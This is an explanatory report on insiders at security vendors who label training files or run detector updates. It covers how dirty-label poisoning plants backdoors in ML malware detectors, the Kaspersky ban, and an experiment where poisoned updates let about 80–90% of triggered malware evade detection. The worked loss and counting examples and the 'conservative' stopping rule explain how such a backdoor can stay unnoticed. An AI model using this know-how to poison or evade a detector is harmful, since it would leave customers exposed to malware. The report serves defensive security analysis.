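# Insider threats from staff who label training data or manage model updates at security companies

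## How malware detectors learn from labelled files

A malware detector is a program that judges whether a file is malicious or benign. Antivirus companies used to write its rules by hand. An analyst studied a malicious program, picked out a sequence of bytes or some other feature that identified it, and added this fingerprint to a database. *Machine Learning for Malware Detection*, an undated white paper from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, explains that this stopped working because hundreds of thousands of malicious files began to appear every day, and a small change to a file was enough to stop its fingerprint from matching. Vendors added trained classifiers, programs that derive their own rules from a large collection of files already labelled as malicious or benign.

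Each file used to train a malware detector has a label, either malicious or benign. The training software relies on this label alone to determine whether the file is malicious. A person who can change labels, or who runs the training, can therefore change what the detector catches on every customer's computer.

### One file's path to a verdict

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset of more than 3.2 million files for training and testing malware detectors. Its labels are based on results from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. When somebody uploaded a Windows program, Joyce and colleagues fetched the scan results within a day of the upload and again at least 90 days later. They labelled the program malicious if five or more products with no known business ties to one another flagged it, and benign if no product flagged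 it in a scan at least 30 days after the upload. They discarded programs that met neither condition.

Joyce and colleagues waited before labelling files because early verdicts can be wrong. Their dataset includes 6,315 files that every product initially passed as clean and at least five later flagged. A label therefore records a verdict as of some date, and the number of products that must flag a file before it is labelled malicious is a convention. Joyce and colleagues required five, while Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) required four in *TESSERACT*, a study mostly of Android apps.

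Commercial pipelines start in much the same way. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), two of whom did the work at the security company FireEye, describe a typical one in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. The vendor gets labelled files from platforms like VirusTotal and adds a smaller set that its own staff have vetted. It needs tens to hundreds of millions of files, largely because legitimate software is so varied, and nobody can examine them all. Kaspersky's paper describes manual labelling by experts as expensive and recommends grouping similar new files first to make better use of the experts' time. When files are grouped this way, one person's decision can determine the labels of many files.

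Next, software converts the file into a form the model can process. EMBER2024 uses a list of 2,568 numbers that record features such as the file's size, the frequency of each byte value, the contents of its headers and details of its digital signature. Other detectors read the raw bytes. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as possible.

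A malware detector will use any pattern in its labelled training files that helps it identify malware, including patterns nobody intended. Kaspersky gives the example of a training set in which, by oversight, every file above 10 megabytes is labelled malware, and all of those labels are correct. A model trained on it will treat large size as proof that a file is malicious and raise false alarms on large, harmless programs.

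The model is then tested on files it has not seen. Joyce and colleagues trained on 52 weeks of files and tested on the following 12 weeks, which mimics real use, where a detector faces malware newer than its training data. Researchers have often skipped this precaution. When Kan and colleagues re-ran well-known Android detectors with the files in proper time order and a realistic share of malware, performance was up to 50% lower than under the flawed set-ups.

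If the results satisfy the vendor, it releases the model to customers' machines or to a cloud service that those machines consult. The product then scores our Windows program and automatically allows or blocks it.

### Counting the mistakes

A detector produces a false positive when it calls a benign file malicious, and a false negative when it calls a malicious file benign. Its detection rate is the share of ordinary malware that it catches. Joyce and colleagues report a detection rate of 94.48% for their baseline model when they allow it to wrongly flag 1% of benign files. The first two rows of the table convert those percentages into approximate counts for their test set. The last row is hypothetical and adds 1,000 malicious files that carry a trigger, a mark that activates a flaw somebody has planted in the model.

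| Files tested | Called malicious | Called benign | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303,000 ordinary malicious files | 286,270 | 16,730 (false negatives) | Detection rate 94.48% |
| 303,000 benign files | 3,030 (false positives) | 299,970 | False positive rate 1% |
| 1,000 malicious files with a trigger (invented) | 20 | 980 (false negatives) | Evasion rate 98% |

The evasion rate is the share of trigger-carrying malware that the detector misses. It has its own row because it barely affects the overall detection rate. Across all 304,000 malicious files in the table, the detector still catches 94.2%, a drop of 0.3 points that is probably too small to prompt an investigation. The drop would be even smaller in practice, because a vendor's test files contain no triggers unless somebody has put them there.

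Reducing one kind of mistake also tends to increase the other. A 1% false positive rate is acceptable in a benchmark but far too high for a product, because it would mean 500 false alarms on a computer with 50,000 harmless programs. In Kaspersky's paper, even one false positive in a million is a concern, because the product may respond by deleting a driver that the operating system needs. Vendors therefore have a legitimate reason to quickly correct labels from malicious to benign, and an attacker inside the company would want to make the same kind of change.

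### Why vendors keep retraining

A detector becomes less accurate over time even if nobody changes it. Malware authors rewrite their programs to add functions and escape detection, and *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit early versions to public scanning tools. As a result, the files the detector scans no longer resemble the files it was trained on, a problem researchers call concept drift.

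How fast a detector's accuracy declines depends heavily on the platform. The Android benchmark *LAMDA* (2025) includes a test on malware that exactly four antivirus engines had flagged, which is presumably a hard case. The detector's F1 score, a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.85 when training and test files came from the same period. It was 0.24 on later files and 0.13 on the latest. Kan and colleagues found drift less pronounced on Windows, and the EMBER2024 baseline for that platform performed well throughout its 12 test weeks, although it did worse on 75 malware families absent from its training data.

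Benign software changes too, so a vendor that never retrained its detector would miss new malware and also flag its customers' new software as malicious. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a detector that reads raw bytes, leaving out every harmless program built with one set of developer tools. The model was nearly perfect on programs built with the tools represented in training, but it gave 18% of the excluded programs a maliciousness score above 0.999.

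The usual remedy is a repeated cycle in which the vendor collects new files, has experts label a selection of them (often the ones least like the earlier data), adds these to the training data, then retrains, tests and releases the detector. The update set is the newly collected labelled files on which the vendor retrains an existing detector. *Trident* describes this cycle as effective but costly and slow because it needs expert labelling.

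Vendors can choose when to retrain their models. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies: never retraining, retraining on every new batch, and retraining only when a statistical test signals that the files have changed. The third policy was nearly as accurate as retraining on every batch and needed fewer new models. The models told Android malware families apart, which is easier to study than telling malware from benign files, and the researchers tuned them on the test data, so the exact accuracies mean little for a product. The comparison between policies is more useful. Vendors still need fresh labels whenever they retrain.

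*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that true labels usually arrive after a significant delay. Joyce and colleagues were able to wait 90 days for the antivirus products' verdicts to settle. A vendor whose customers are under attack now cannot always wait that long, and the less it waits, the more it depends on early scan results and the judgement of its own staff.

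Retraining a security model also produces new false positives and false negatives, even when its overall accuracy improves. Google Cloud calls these new errors churn. If this month's detector misses a file that last month's caught, the cause may be churn, but the miss may also be the only visible sign that someone has tampered with the update.

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The poisoning rate is the share of the data that the attacker has corrupted. For example, if an attacker corrupts 32 files in an update set of 32,000, the poisoning rate is 0.1%.

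Some poisoning aims at general damage. The attacker wants the detector to be less accurate across the board, and the vendor will probably notice, since the test results drop. A backdoor is a narrower thing. It is a learned flaw that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger is present, and leaves its other answers alone. Severi and colleagues put the attacker's ideal in a few symbols. Write F for the honestly trained detector and F_b for the one with the backdoor, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. For every ordinary file x, the two agree:

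F_b(x) = F(x)

For a malicious file x_b that carries the trigger, they part:

F(x_b) = 1, but F_b(x_b) = 0

Real backdoors only approximate this, and only experiments can show how closely. But the formula shows why a good score on ordinary files cannot rule out a backdoor. A backdoor works by the same mechanism as Kaspersky's 10-megabyte rule, except that someone created the regularity on purpose.

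In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the malicious file, not the model, to exploit a weakness the detector already has. *AI under Attack*, a 2019 Kaspersky paper by Chistyakov and Andreev, describes a well-known case. Researchers found that a product from the security company Cylance gave special treatment to a popular online game. They copied strings of text from the game's main program into malicious files, and the product stopped detecting those files.

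From the outside, the Cylance flaw looks just like a backdoor, because adding a certain mark lets malware through. But the researchers found a weakness that Cylance itself had built in, without anyone poisoning the training data for them. Finding a mark that switches off detection therefore does not show that an insider planted it. To show that, the company needs records of who set which labels and who ran which update.

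Poisoning takes two forms, which differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker gives training files false labels, for instance by marking malware with the trigger as benign. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters files but cannot control their labels, which the vendor's normal process assigns.

Most published work on malware detectors assumes an outside attacker, who can upload files to a platform and hope that a vendor collects them. For this reason, *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) treats retraining on external feeds as an attack surface. Outsiders can sometimes cause wrong labels even though they cannot set labels themselves. Chistyakov and Andreev report that people have put clean files with inserted malware features into VirusTotal's data, so that one scanner's mistaken verdict spread to others. An employee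 with the right access can set a wrong label directly.

### Insiders and three kinds of collusion

An insider is an employee or contractor who abuses their legitimate access. The relevant staff at a security company are labellers, who set, confirm or override labels, and update managers, who control the detector's retraining, testing or release. A labeller who makes an honest mistake is not an insider in this sense, though the wrong label has the same effect on training.

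D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues, in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor!* (2023), count these staff as part of the company's trusted computing base, meaning everything that must behave correctly for its security to hold. They warn that a "colluded" employee could easily plant a backdoor by dirty-label poisoning. The scenario is theoretical, and they do not say with whom the employee colludes. That question has at least three answers, which call for different defences.

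The employee may work with an outside party, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, that wants to keep its malware from being detected. The outsider may pay or threaten the employee, who has access to the labels or the update. The company sees only what the employee does, which may amount to a few dozen label changes that look like ordinary corrections.

Employees may also collude with each other. A labeller could collude with the colleague who reviews the labels, or with the update manager who decides whether a test result is good enough. Many controls depend on a second person objecting, which this kind of collusion prevents. An outside party may also be involved, but then needs to recruit two people instead of one. From here on, "colluding employee" means an insider who abuses legitimate access by agreement with an outside party, another employee, or both.

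The remaining possibility is that the company itself orders the attack. D'Onghia and colleagues name the antivirus vendor as a possible attacker, and add that some vendors build their products on detection engines bought from competitors, who could sell them a backdoored engine. A vendor's management might act for its own reasons or under government pressure. An employee who carries out such an order betrays the customers but not the employer. Requiring two managers to approve every release does not prevent this when both have received the same instruction, so any check has to come from outside the company.

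## Why labelling and update staff are part of the trusted computing base

The term "trusted computing base" comes from work on secure operating systems, where a component is called trusted if security depends on it, whether or not it deserves the trust. The US standards institute NIST defines the base in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", meaning the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy (a short statement of what the system must guarantee).

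NIST's list leaves out people, although security engineers often count them. The argument for counting them is that a protection mechanism relies on the information its administrators enter. If an administrator wrongly records that a clerk has top-secret clearance, even a perfect operating system will show the clerk top-secret files. Labels play the same part in training a malware detector. If the labels are false, the training software can work flawlessly and still produce a detector that lets chosen malware through.

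Something belongs to the trusted computing base if its misbehaviour can make the security policy fail even when every other part works as intended.

Whether labelling and update staff are part of the trusted computing base depends on the security policy. One workable policy is that the detector on customers' machines comes from the approved training procedure and honest labels, and that every customer receives it on time. Under this policy, a deliberate false label is a breach, while an honest labelling mistake is a quality problem. A policy that the detector catches all malware would be no use, because no detector does and anyone who writes new malware could break it.

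If a second person must confirm every label and actually examines each file, one dishonest labeller can no longer break the security policy alone. Strictly speaking, the pair then replaces the individual labeller in the trusted computing base. Engineers try to keep the base small because they have to vouch for everything in it, which is harder to do for people than for code.

### Five jobs and what each can change

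Companies divide the work differently, and at a small company one engineer may do several of the jobs below. The table assumes that a different person does each job and that nobody's work needs approval.

| Job | What this person can change | Who would normally notice | What a customer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who sets verdicts | The label on one file, or on a whole group of similar files | A colleague who sees that other vendors disagree | Whether other products flag the same file |
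| Maintainer of the allow-list | Which files or publishers the product passes regardless of the model | Anyone who reads the list, or who investigates an infection | Whether the product passes a file known to be malicious |
| Engineer who assembles the update set | Which files go into training, and which rule labels them | A colleague who compares the set with earlier ones | Nothing directly |
| Person who runs training | The data, code and settings that the run really uses | A colleague who repeats the run | Only the finished product's results in tests |
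| Person who approves release | Which model ships, when, and to which customers | Testers whose objections this person overrules, or support staff | The version and date of the latest update |

An analyst is part of the trusted computing base whenever their verdict is final. Disagreement with other vendors is weak evidence against an analyst, since the company employs analysts partly to overrule automated verdicts. Customer complaints don't help much either. Customers protest when an analyst marks a clean program as malicious, because the program stops working, but they see nothing when an analyst marks malware as benign, as a colluding employee would.

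An allow-list specifies which files, or which publishers' signed files, the product should treat as harmless. Its maintainer can let malware through without poisoning training data or retraining a model, so the maintainer is also part of the trusted computing base. This job is easier to supervise than the others in one respect, because a reviewer can read and question an entry on the list, whereas nobody can read a backdoor in a model's parameters. If the vendor uses files from the allow-list as benign training examples, an entry on the list also becomes a training label.

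The engineer who assembles the update set may never touch an individual label, but can still choose the rule that decides which files count as malware. For their own experiments, D'Onghia and colleagues kept a malicious program only if at least 90% of the engines on VirusTotal flagged it, while the EMBER2024 dataset required five engines out of about 70. Many files would count as malware under one rule and be dropped under the other. Both rules are defensible, so a dishonest choice would be hard to spot. The engineer can also leave out a malware family, so that the detector learns nothing new about it. D'Onghia and colleagues suspect that vendors already discard many uninteresting files each day and favour those that the current product wrongly flags, so a missing file is unlikely to surprise anyone.

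Whoever runs training can replace the agreed data with something else. D'Onghia and colleagues set aside attacks in which someone edits the model's parameters by hand, arguing that this may take unrealistic control over the classifier, or else that the vendor's engineers would have to overlook added or missing layers. That argument is reasonable for an outsider but weaker for the person who runs training, who already has that control and can train on altered data to produce a model with all the usual layers. A reviewer learns little by comparing the new parameters with last month's, since every retraining changes them. A colleague would have to repeat the run from recorded data to find the substitution.

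Unlike the others, the person who approves the release can hold back a good update or send it late to some customers. They can also ship something harmful to everyone at once. A bad release can cause great damage even when nobody intends it. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world.

An approver who sees only the detection rate and the false positive rate cannot tell whether someone upstream has added a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves both rates almost unchanged. Staff upstream therefore remain in the trusted computing base even if the approver is honest. They would be outside it if the approver could see what they had done.

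Customers can check very little of a vendor's labelling and update work. They can read a version number, send a suspicious file to several scanners, or look up a product's results in independent tests, which mostly measure performance on ordinary malware. Their most effective protection is probably to have a second vendor's product examine important files, so that one vendor's staff can't decide the outcome alone.

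### The argument about staff

D'Onghia and colleagues count labelling and update staff as part of the trusted computing base. They warn that one of these staff could easily plant a backdoor, because such staff have direct access to the dataset and potentially complete control over training. They support this with a footnote stating that insider threats are not uncommon in technology businesses, but do not describe how any vendor assigns access.

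A labeller who can break the security policy is part of the trusted computing base, however difficult breaking it would be. The difficulty affects how much a company should spend on guarding against such a breach.

The argument treats two jobs as one, and the word "easily" seems right for some of these staff but doubtful for others. A labeller can change labels but may have no say in training, while an update manager may control training but never label a file. D'Onghia and colleagues say their dirty-label attack needs extensive control over the updating process and substantial access to the training data. That fits an update manager, or one employee with both sets of permissions, much better than an analyst who labels a queue of files. Their best dirty-label results also came at a poisoning rate of 30%, far more than one person could relabel by hand in a large update set.

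D'Onghia and colleagues note that antivirus programs often combine several techniques, including matching known signatures and watching how a program behaves, because each has weaknesses. Another technique may still catch malware that slips past a poisoned classifier. This limits what a labeller can do, and it means that someone can be in the classifier's trusted computing base without being able to defeat the whole product.

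But the layers of defence may depend on the same people. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025), a study of false labels in Android malware detection, notes that human analysts usually write the signatures, though software can also generate them. New malware has no signature until a person or program writes one, and an analyst who labels a malicious file benign may also be the person who would have written its signature.

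### How many labels people set

The case for worrying about labellers would be much weaker if people hardly ever set labels, and most labels do seem to come from machines. In the typical pipeline that Severi and colleagues describe, a vendor's own staff vet only a small set of files. Lan and colleagues describe much the same arrangement for Android, with the benign apps taken from Google's store. Neither group gives the share of labels that people set, which probably varies a good deal between vendors.

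Automated labels also depend on people. A detector trained on the verdicts of other companies' engines depends on whatever produced those verdicts, including analysts the vendor has never met. Lan and colleagues call this a "transitive trust dependency." Under EMBER2024's rule, one such analyst usually can't do much, because a program counts as benign only if no engine flags it. If a dishonest analyst stops one engine from flagging a malicious program, the other engines' flags remain. The vendor therefore depends on the engines as a group, and no single analyst is part of its trusted computing base as long as the engines reach their verdicts independently.

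Antivirus engines do not always reach their verdicts independently. Lan and colleagues took harmless Android apps, added a small file that engines already recognised as malicious, and found that an average of 20 engines then flagged the apps. These verdicts look like broad agreement, but they all rested on the one added file. The experiment does not demonstrate the attack a vendor would worry about here, because it made clean apps look malicious and a criminal would want malware to look clean. It does show that the number of engines that agree is a poor measure of how much independent checking has taken place. Lan and colleagues do not assume that vendors retrain their main engines on public data, so it is uncertain how far commercial detectors inherit such errors.

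An engineer at the vendor also has to set up the automation, choosing which engines to count, how many must agree, and what happens to files on which they disagree. Changing one of these settings can relabel more files than an analyst could review in a career. If a vendor has a language model set verdicts, whoever writes its instructions or picks the model can affect as many files. Automation shifts influence from the many people who label files one at a time to the few who write the rules, so I expect the trusted computing base to contain fewer people, each with more power.

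The files that staff label by hand may matter more than their number suggests. A company vets a small set to have some labels it can rely on. If it uses that set to check the automated labels or test the finished model, a labeller who corrupts the set also makes other errors harder to find.

Severi and colleagues also report that security companies are generally risk-averse about training and prefer to do it in-house, or to rent the hardware while keeping full control of the software. This keeps outside contractors away from the model but doesn't protect it from employees, who have that control.

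### Engines bought from another company

Some products use a detector that the seller did not train. D'Onghia and colleagues liken the risk of using a competitor's engine to the risk of building on a ready-made model downloaded from the internet. In both cases, the buyer gets a finished model and cannot see the labels used to train it.

Severi and colleagues had thought this kind of threat was difficult to apply directly to malware detection because security companies prefer to train their models in-house. The two views are compatible if they describe different companies. A large vendor may train everything itself, while a smaller one licenses an engine and sells it under its own name (white-labelling).

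Suppose that a company licenses the engine, and that its own staff are honest and competent but a labeller at the supplier is not. If the company's product relies on the engine for its verdicts, the policy can fail. By the test, the supplier's labellers and update managers therefore belong to the company's trusted computing base, although the company did not hire them and can't inspect their work. Running a second engine from an unrelated source and blocking whatever either one flags gives the company some protection, but it also produces more false positives.

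The customer is even worse off, because the company named on the product may not be the one whose staff set the labels. US officials raised this point when they banned Kaspersky's software and extended the ban to other companies' products that contained it.

### When the vendor itself is the part that misbehaves

The discussion so far has treated the vendor as honest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) applies much the same reasoning to an entire company. The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, ran the case, which began with a Justice Department referral in August 2021. The determination barred Kaspersky from new US business in its antivirus and cybersecurity products from 20 July 2024, and from supplying updates to existing customers from 29 September. Threat intelligence reports, training courses and consulting that were purely informational or educational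 stayed legal.

The Bureau wrote that the risk lay in whether someone could use Kaspersky's products strategically to harm the United States. It did not dispute that the products catch malware. It gave three grounds for its concern. First, Kaspersky is subject to Russian law, which obliges it to help the FSB security service on request. Second, its software gives it access to sensitive data on customers' machines. Third, it can install malicious software on those machines, or withhold signature updates from chosen customers and leave them exposed.

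The Bureau noted that Kaspersky has several thousand employees in Russia and elsewhere who develop the code, compile the threat signatures and manage the threat information that reaches customers' devices. It reasoned that the Russian government could act through the company or through employees under the government's direction. The Bureau considered internal data rules inadequate because Kaspersky's leaders can change them at will and its engineers can bypass them by designing flaws into the software.

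The Bureau rejected the safeguards Kaspersky proposed. It said that changes to the company's American operations and staffing would do little while employees abroad, including in Russia, kept their access to the technical systems. In terms of the table above, Kaspersky would have changed the people American customers dealt with but left in place those who could alter or delay an update. Kaspersky also proposed technical measures, but the Bureau said these did not address the deliberate withholding of new signatures. Withholding is hard to audit because, unlike malicious code, a missing signature leaves nothing in the product to inspect.

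The day after the announcement, Kaspersky (2024) said it had proposed a system for a trusted third party to verify the security of its products. It attributed the decision to the geopolitical climate and "theoretical concerns" rather than a thorough evaluation of those products. It also denied doing anything to threaten US security and mentioned its good results in independent tests.

The complaint about theory is accurate. The published determination is based on what Kaspersky or the Russian state could do, and it cites no occasion on which Kaspersky's staff withheld a signature or planted anything. It covers signatures, source code and customers' data, and doesn't mention poisoned labels or trained models. It is therefore no evidence that insiders at Kaspersky have abused a detector. But membership of the trusted computing base depends on what a party could do, so a clean record does not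 take anyone out of it. Good independent test results don't either, because a good score on ordinary files can't rule out a backdoor.

Kaspersky's argument about geopolitics is stronger. Every antivirus vendor has staff who compile signatures, and can withhold a signature from a customer. The Bureau distinguished Kaspersky from other vendors by the government that could give it orders, which the United States had formally designated a foreign adversary. A customer in another country could make the same argument about an American vendor and American law. The test identifies who has the power to break the policy, and how likely they are to use that power is a separate and, in this case, political judgement.

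Outsiders can't fully assess whether third-party verification would have worked, because the Bureau's detailed answers to Kaspersky's proposals are in an appendix that it kept confidential to protect business information. Kaspersky said it would begin winding down its US operations on 20 July 2024 because business there was no longer viable, the legal blog International Trade Insights reported. Its American customers had to move to other vendors and now have to trust those vendors' labellers and update managers.

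## How mislabelled files plant a backdoor, and how well it worked in tests

If a trigger appears only on files labelled benign, the detector learns through ordinary training to treat it as a sign that a file is harmless. Dirty-label poisoning relies on this, so the insider does not have to edit the detector.

### The loss that training minimises

Let f be the detector and f(x) its score for a file x, from 0 for benign to 1 for malicious. Let y be the file's label on the same scale. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how far the score is from the label. It is near zero when the two agree, and large when the score is near one end of the scale and the label is at the other. Training adjusts the detector's parameters to minimize the total loss over all the files.

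Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, separate the loss of a poisoned update into one part for the clean data and one for the poisoned files. Written as sums over files, it is:

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over the honest files + Σ L(f(x), 0) over the poisoned files

The 0 in the second sum is the label "benign". Xin and colleagues study an outsider who submits altered benign programs and cannot change labels, so the label is correct in their case. It is false when a colluding employee supplies the poisoned files, because those files are malware. The training software cannot distinguish correct labels from false ones, because its list of files doesn't show which sum a file belongs to.

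Deep neural networks offer little protection against a false label, even on a file that looks very much like malware. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the training examples completely random labels. The networks still learned to reproduce every label, although they did badly on new examples.

A few false labels can also add far more to the training loss than their number suggests. A common loss function is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the labelled answer. Suppose last month's detector is 99% sure of the right answer on every file. A correctly labelled file then adds −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, to the total loss, while a malicious file labelled benign adds −ln(0.01), or about 4.6.

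If an update contains 200 mislabelled files and 20,000 correctly labelled ones, the correctly labelled files add 201 to the loss and the mislabelled files add 921. The mislabelled files make up 1% of the update but 82% of the loss, so training can reduce the loss most by changing the detector's answers on them.

A benign file that carries the trigger and has its true label adds only 0.01, because the old detector already classifies it correctly. Xin and colleagues also argue that correct labels do little to make an already trained detector learn the trigger. They consider backdoors typically easier to plant when the attacker can flip labels.

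### A counting example

The detector could reduce its loss on the mislabelled files in several ways. It could flag all malware less readily, but that would raise its loss on the correctly labelled malware. It could memorise the 200 files individually, but that would not help the attacker's next piece of malware evade detection. It could also learn to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is safe.

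In a simplified example, a training set contains 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files, all correctly labelled, and the files' ordinary features separate the two groups perfectly. None of the files carries the trigger. An insider then adds 200 malicious files that carry the trigger and labels them benign, which gives a poisoning rate of about 1% (200 of 20,200 files).

All 200 marked files are now labelled "benign". A detector that ignores the mark and relies on ordinary features will classify them as malicious, contradicting all 200 labels, while one that treats the mark as proof of harmlessness will match every label in the set. Training favours the rule with fewer mismatches, which here is the false rule that marked files are harmless.

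If 200 more malicious files that carry the mark are then added with the correct label, the share of marked files labelled benign falls from 100% to half, and relying on the mark no longer reduces the number of disagreements.

| Training data | Marked files labelled benign | Marked files labelled malicious | Share of marked files labelled benign | Disagreements if the detector ignores the mark | Disagreements if it calls every marked file benign |
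|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 honest files | 0 | 0 | No marked files | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus 200 marked malicious files with false labels | 200 | 0 | 100% | 200 | 0 |
| The same again, plus 200 marked malicious files with correct labels | 200 | 200 | 50% | 200 | 200 |

Correctly labelled files weaken the backdoor only if they are malware that carries the mark. Benign files with the mark would strengthen it, because their true labels also pair the mark with "benign". A vendor that does not know which mark is the trigger cannot add the right malware on purpose, but honest colleagues may happen to label other malware that carries the mark, which would dilute the false labels.

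The counts also show how one mark can outweigh everything else in a file. A very simple detector could treat each feature as separate evidence and multiply the odds. To avoid zeros, it would add one to each count of marked files and two to each total. After the poisoning, the adjusted counts are 201 marked files out of 10,202 labelled benign and 1 out of 10,002 labelled malicious, so the mark is about 197 times as common among files labelled benign.

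Suppose a new malicious file's other features favour "malicious" by 99 to 1. With the mark, the odds become about 2 to 1 in favour of "benign", and the file gets through. If the other features favour "malicious" by 1,000 to 1, the detector still catches it. Once the 200 correctly labelled files are in the training data, the mark is equally common under both labels, so the odds on the first file return to 99 to 1 in favour of "malicious".

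The backdoor barely affects how the detector classifies files without the mark. Of the 10,200 files in the poisoned set that look like malware, 98% are still labelled "malicious", so even a detector that ignored the mark would probably still learn to classify such files as malicious. If the insider had mislabelled 200 malicious files with nothing in common, there would have been no shared feature for the detector to link to the wrong label, and it would probably catch the attacker's next file.

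Mislabelling files without adding a mark can still make a model worse overall. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* cites work on spam filters in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate made detection significantly worse.

### Two tasks in one detector

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with a backdoor as having learned two tasks, its intended one and the attacker's. The sums in the loss correspond to these tasks. Whether a detector can do both well depends on how cleanly it can separate marked files from unmarked ones.

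The separation is easiest to see in a linear detector, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Write x for the list of a file's features, w for the list of weights, b for a constant, and v for the change that the trigger makes to the features. The score of the marked file is:

w · (x + v) + b = (w · x + b) + w · v

The bracketed part is the score the file would have had without the trigger. The trigger adds the same amount, w · v, whatever else the file contains. If poisoned training makes w · v strongly negative (towards "benign"), the classifier will pass marked malware as benign. An unmarked file's score doesn't include the w · v term.

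*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) develops this kind of picture into a theory for linear-type models and idealised data with two classes. There, accuracy on clean data depends on one quantity and the attack's success on another. Real networks are not linear, so the theory supports the general mechanism better than any particular number.

In *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems*, He, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that malware detectors poisoned with a backdoor were not necessarily easier to fool with ordinary evasion attacks, whereas poisoned image models were. They suggest the difference arises because an attacker can alter a program only in limited ways if it is to keep working.

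### What the counting example leaves out

In the counting example, the detector's input already records whether each file carries the mark. A network that reads raw bytes has to learn to detect the mark.

Image classifiers learn backdoors easily. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an early demonstration in which researchers put a visible patch on a few training images and changed their labels. The attack succeeded almost every time and left accuracy on normal images essentially unchanged.

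Malware detectors seem harder to backdoor. D'Onghia and colleagues conclude from their tests that large networks such as MalConv, which reads raw bytes, do not easily learn simple triggers. They suspect that the layers that pass on only the strongest features discard the trigger's contribution.

The evasion rate depends on more than the poisoning rate. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) identifies three factors that together determine a backdoor's effect: the share of poisoned data, the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. That distribution differs between vendors, so an attacker who used the same trigger at the same poisoning rate against two companies could get different results.

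The example also assumes that someone has put the mark into the training files, but a labeller may not be able to alter files. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) discusses FLIP, an attack on image classifiers that changes only the labels and still makes the finished model respond to the attacker's trigger. The attacker computes in advance which labels to change, so that training on unaltered images pushes the model in the same direction as training on marked ones would.

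This removes an apparent safeguard, which is separating the staff who handle files from the staff who label them. But the evidence comes from images, and malware detection has only two labels and very different data, so it is too early to assume that the attack carries over.

### The insider experiment

D'Onghia and colleagues tested the attack they expect from a colluding employee. They imitated a vendor updating an existing detector, using two neural networks that read raw bytes, MalConv and AvastNet, both from papers published in 2018.

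The researchers first trained each network on 500,000 files, half malicious and half benign. The malware dated from January 2015 to December 2017, with roughly equal numbers for each month. The update set contained about 64,000 files, again split evenly, with malware from 2018. All the malware came from VirusShare, a malware repository. The benign programs came from clean installations of Windows 10 and from online software collections, and the researchers discarded any that one or more VirusTotal engines flagged.

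This set-up is more careful than many, because the malware in the update is newer than the malware in the detector's first training. The benign files are not ordered by date, since D'Onghia and colleagues found it hard, if not impossible, to date Windows programs. The even split between malware and benign files is also unrealistic. They tried to use a smaller share of malware but could not collect enough benign software to train the networks properly.

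The team put a trigger into malicious files, labelled those files benign, and continued training the existing network on the update data. Training passes over the data many times, and whoever runs it decides when to stop. The team tried two stopping rules, which represent attackers with different priorities.

Under the "progressive" rule, training continues until the loss on the poisoned malware levels off, which gives the attacker the strongest backdoor but makes the detector worse at its normal work. An attacker who wants to avoid attention can accept a weaker backdoor and use the "conservative" rule, which stops training when the detector begins to catch less ordinary malware than it did before the update.

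They then tested each detector on 4,000 malicious files. The table shows the share each detector missed, with the most effective trigger for each poisoned case.

| Detector tested | AvastNet missed | MalConv missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 16% | 6% |
| After an honest update | 1% | 4% |
| After a poisoned update, conservative rule | 82% | 79% |
| After a poisoned update, progressive rule | 90% | 91% |

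After a clean update, AvastNet would have missed about 40 of the 4,000 files. After the progressive attack, it missed 3,600. For MalConv, the numbers are about 160 and 3,640. A clean update is the right comparison because it is normally the vendor's alternative to a poisoned one. The comparison also shows that the detectors had not always missed these files, unlike the Cylance product, which had always missed files with strings from a popular game.

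The conservative attack is probably more worrying for a vendor. Preserving the detector's normal performance lowered the evasion rate by 8 percentage points on AvastNet and 12 on MalConv, but around four in five test files still evaded detection. The progressive attack lowered overall accuracy by several points, which an attentive vendor could notice.

The stopping rule matters because of the two sums in the loss. If a network cannot isolate the trigger cleanly, it can still reduce the loss on the poisoned files by classifying more malware in general as safe. Continued training then strengthens the backdoor but also worsens ordinary detection.

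The evasion rates do not depend on one unusually effective trigger. D'Onghia and colleagues plot the three best triggers for each case. Under the progressive rule, these triggers had evasion rates of 81% to 90% on AvastNet and 84% to 91% on MalConv. Under the conservative rule, the rates were 79% to 82% on AvastNet and 76% to 79% on MalConv. These were the best of the triggers tried, so a typical attempt may do worse.

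With 4,000 test files, chance in the choice of files could move a 90% result by only about one point either way. Differences between training runs could be larger. The experiment gives one figure for each trigger and no spread across repeated runs, so a small gap, such as 90% versus 91%, doesn't show that one trigger works better than another.

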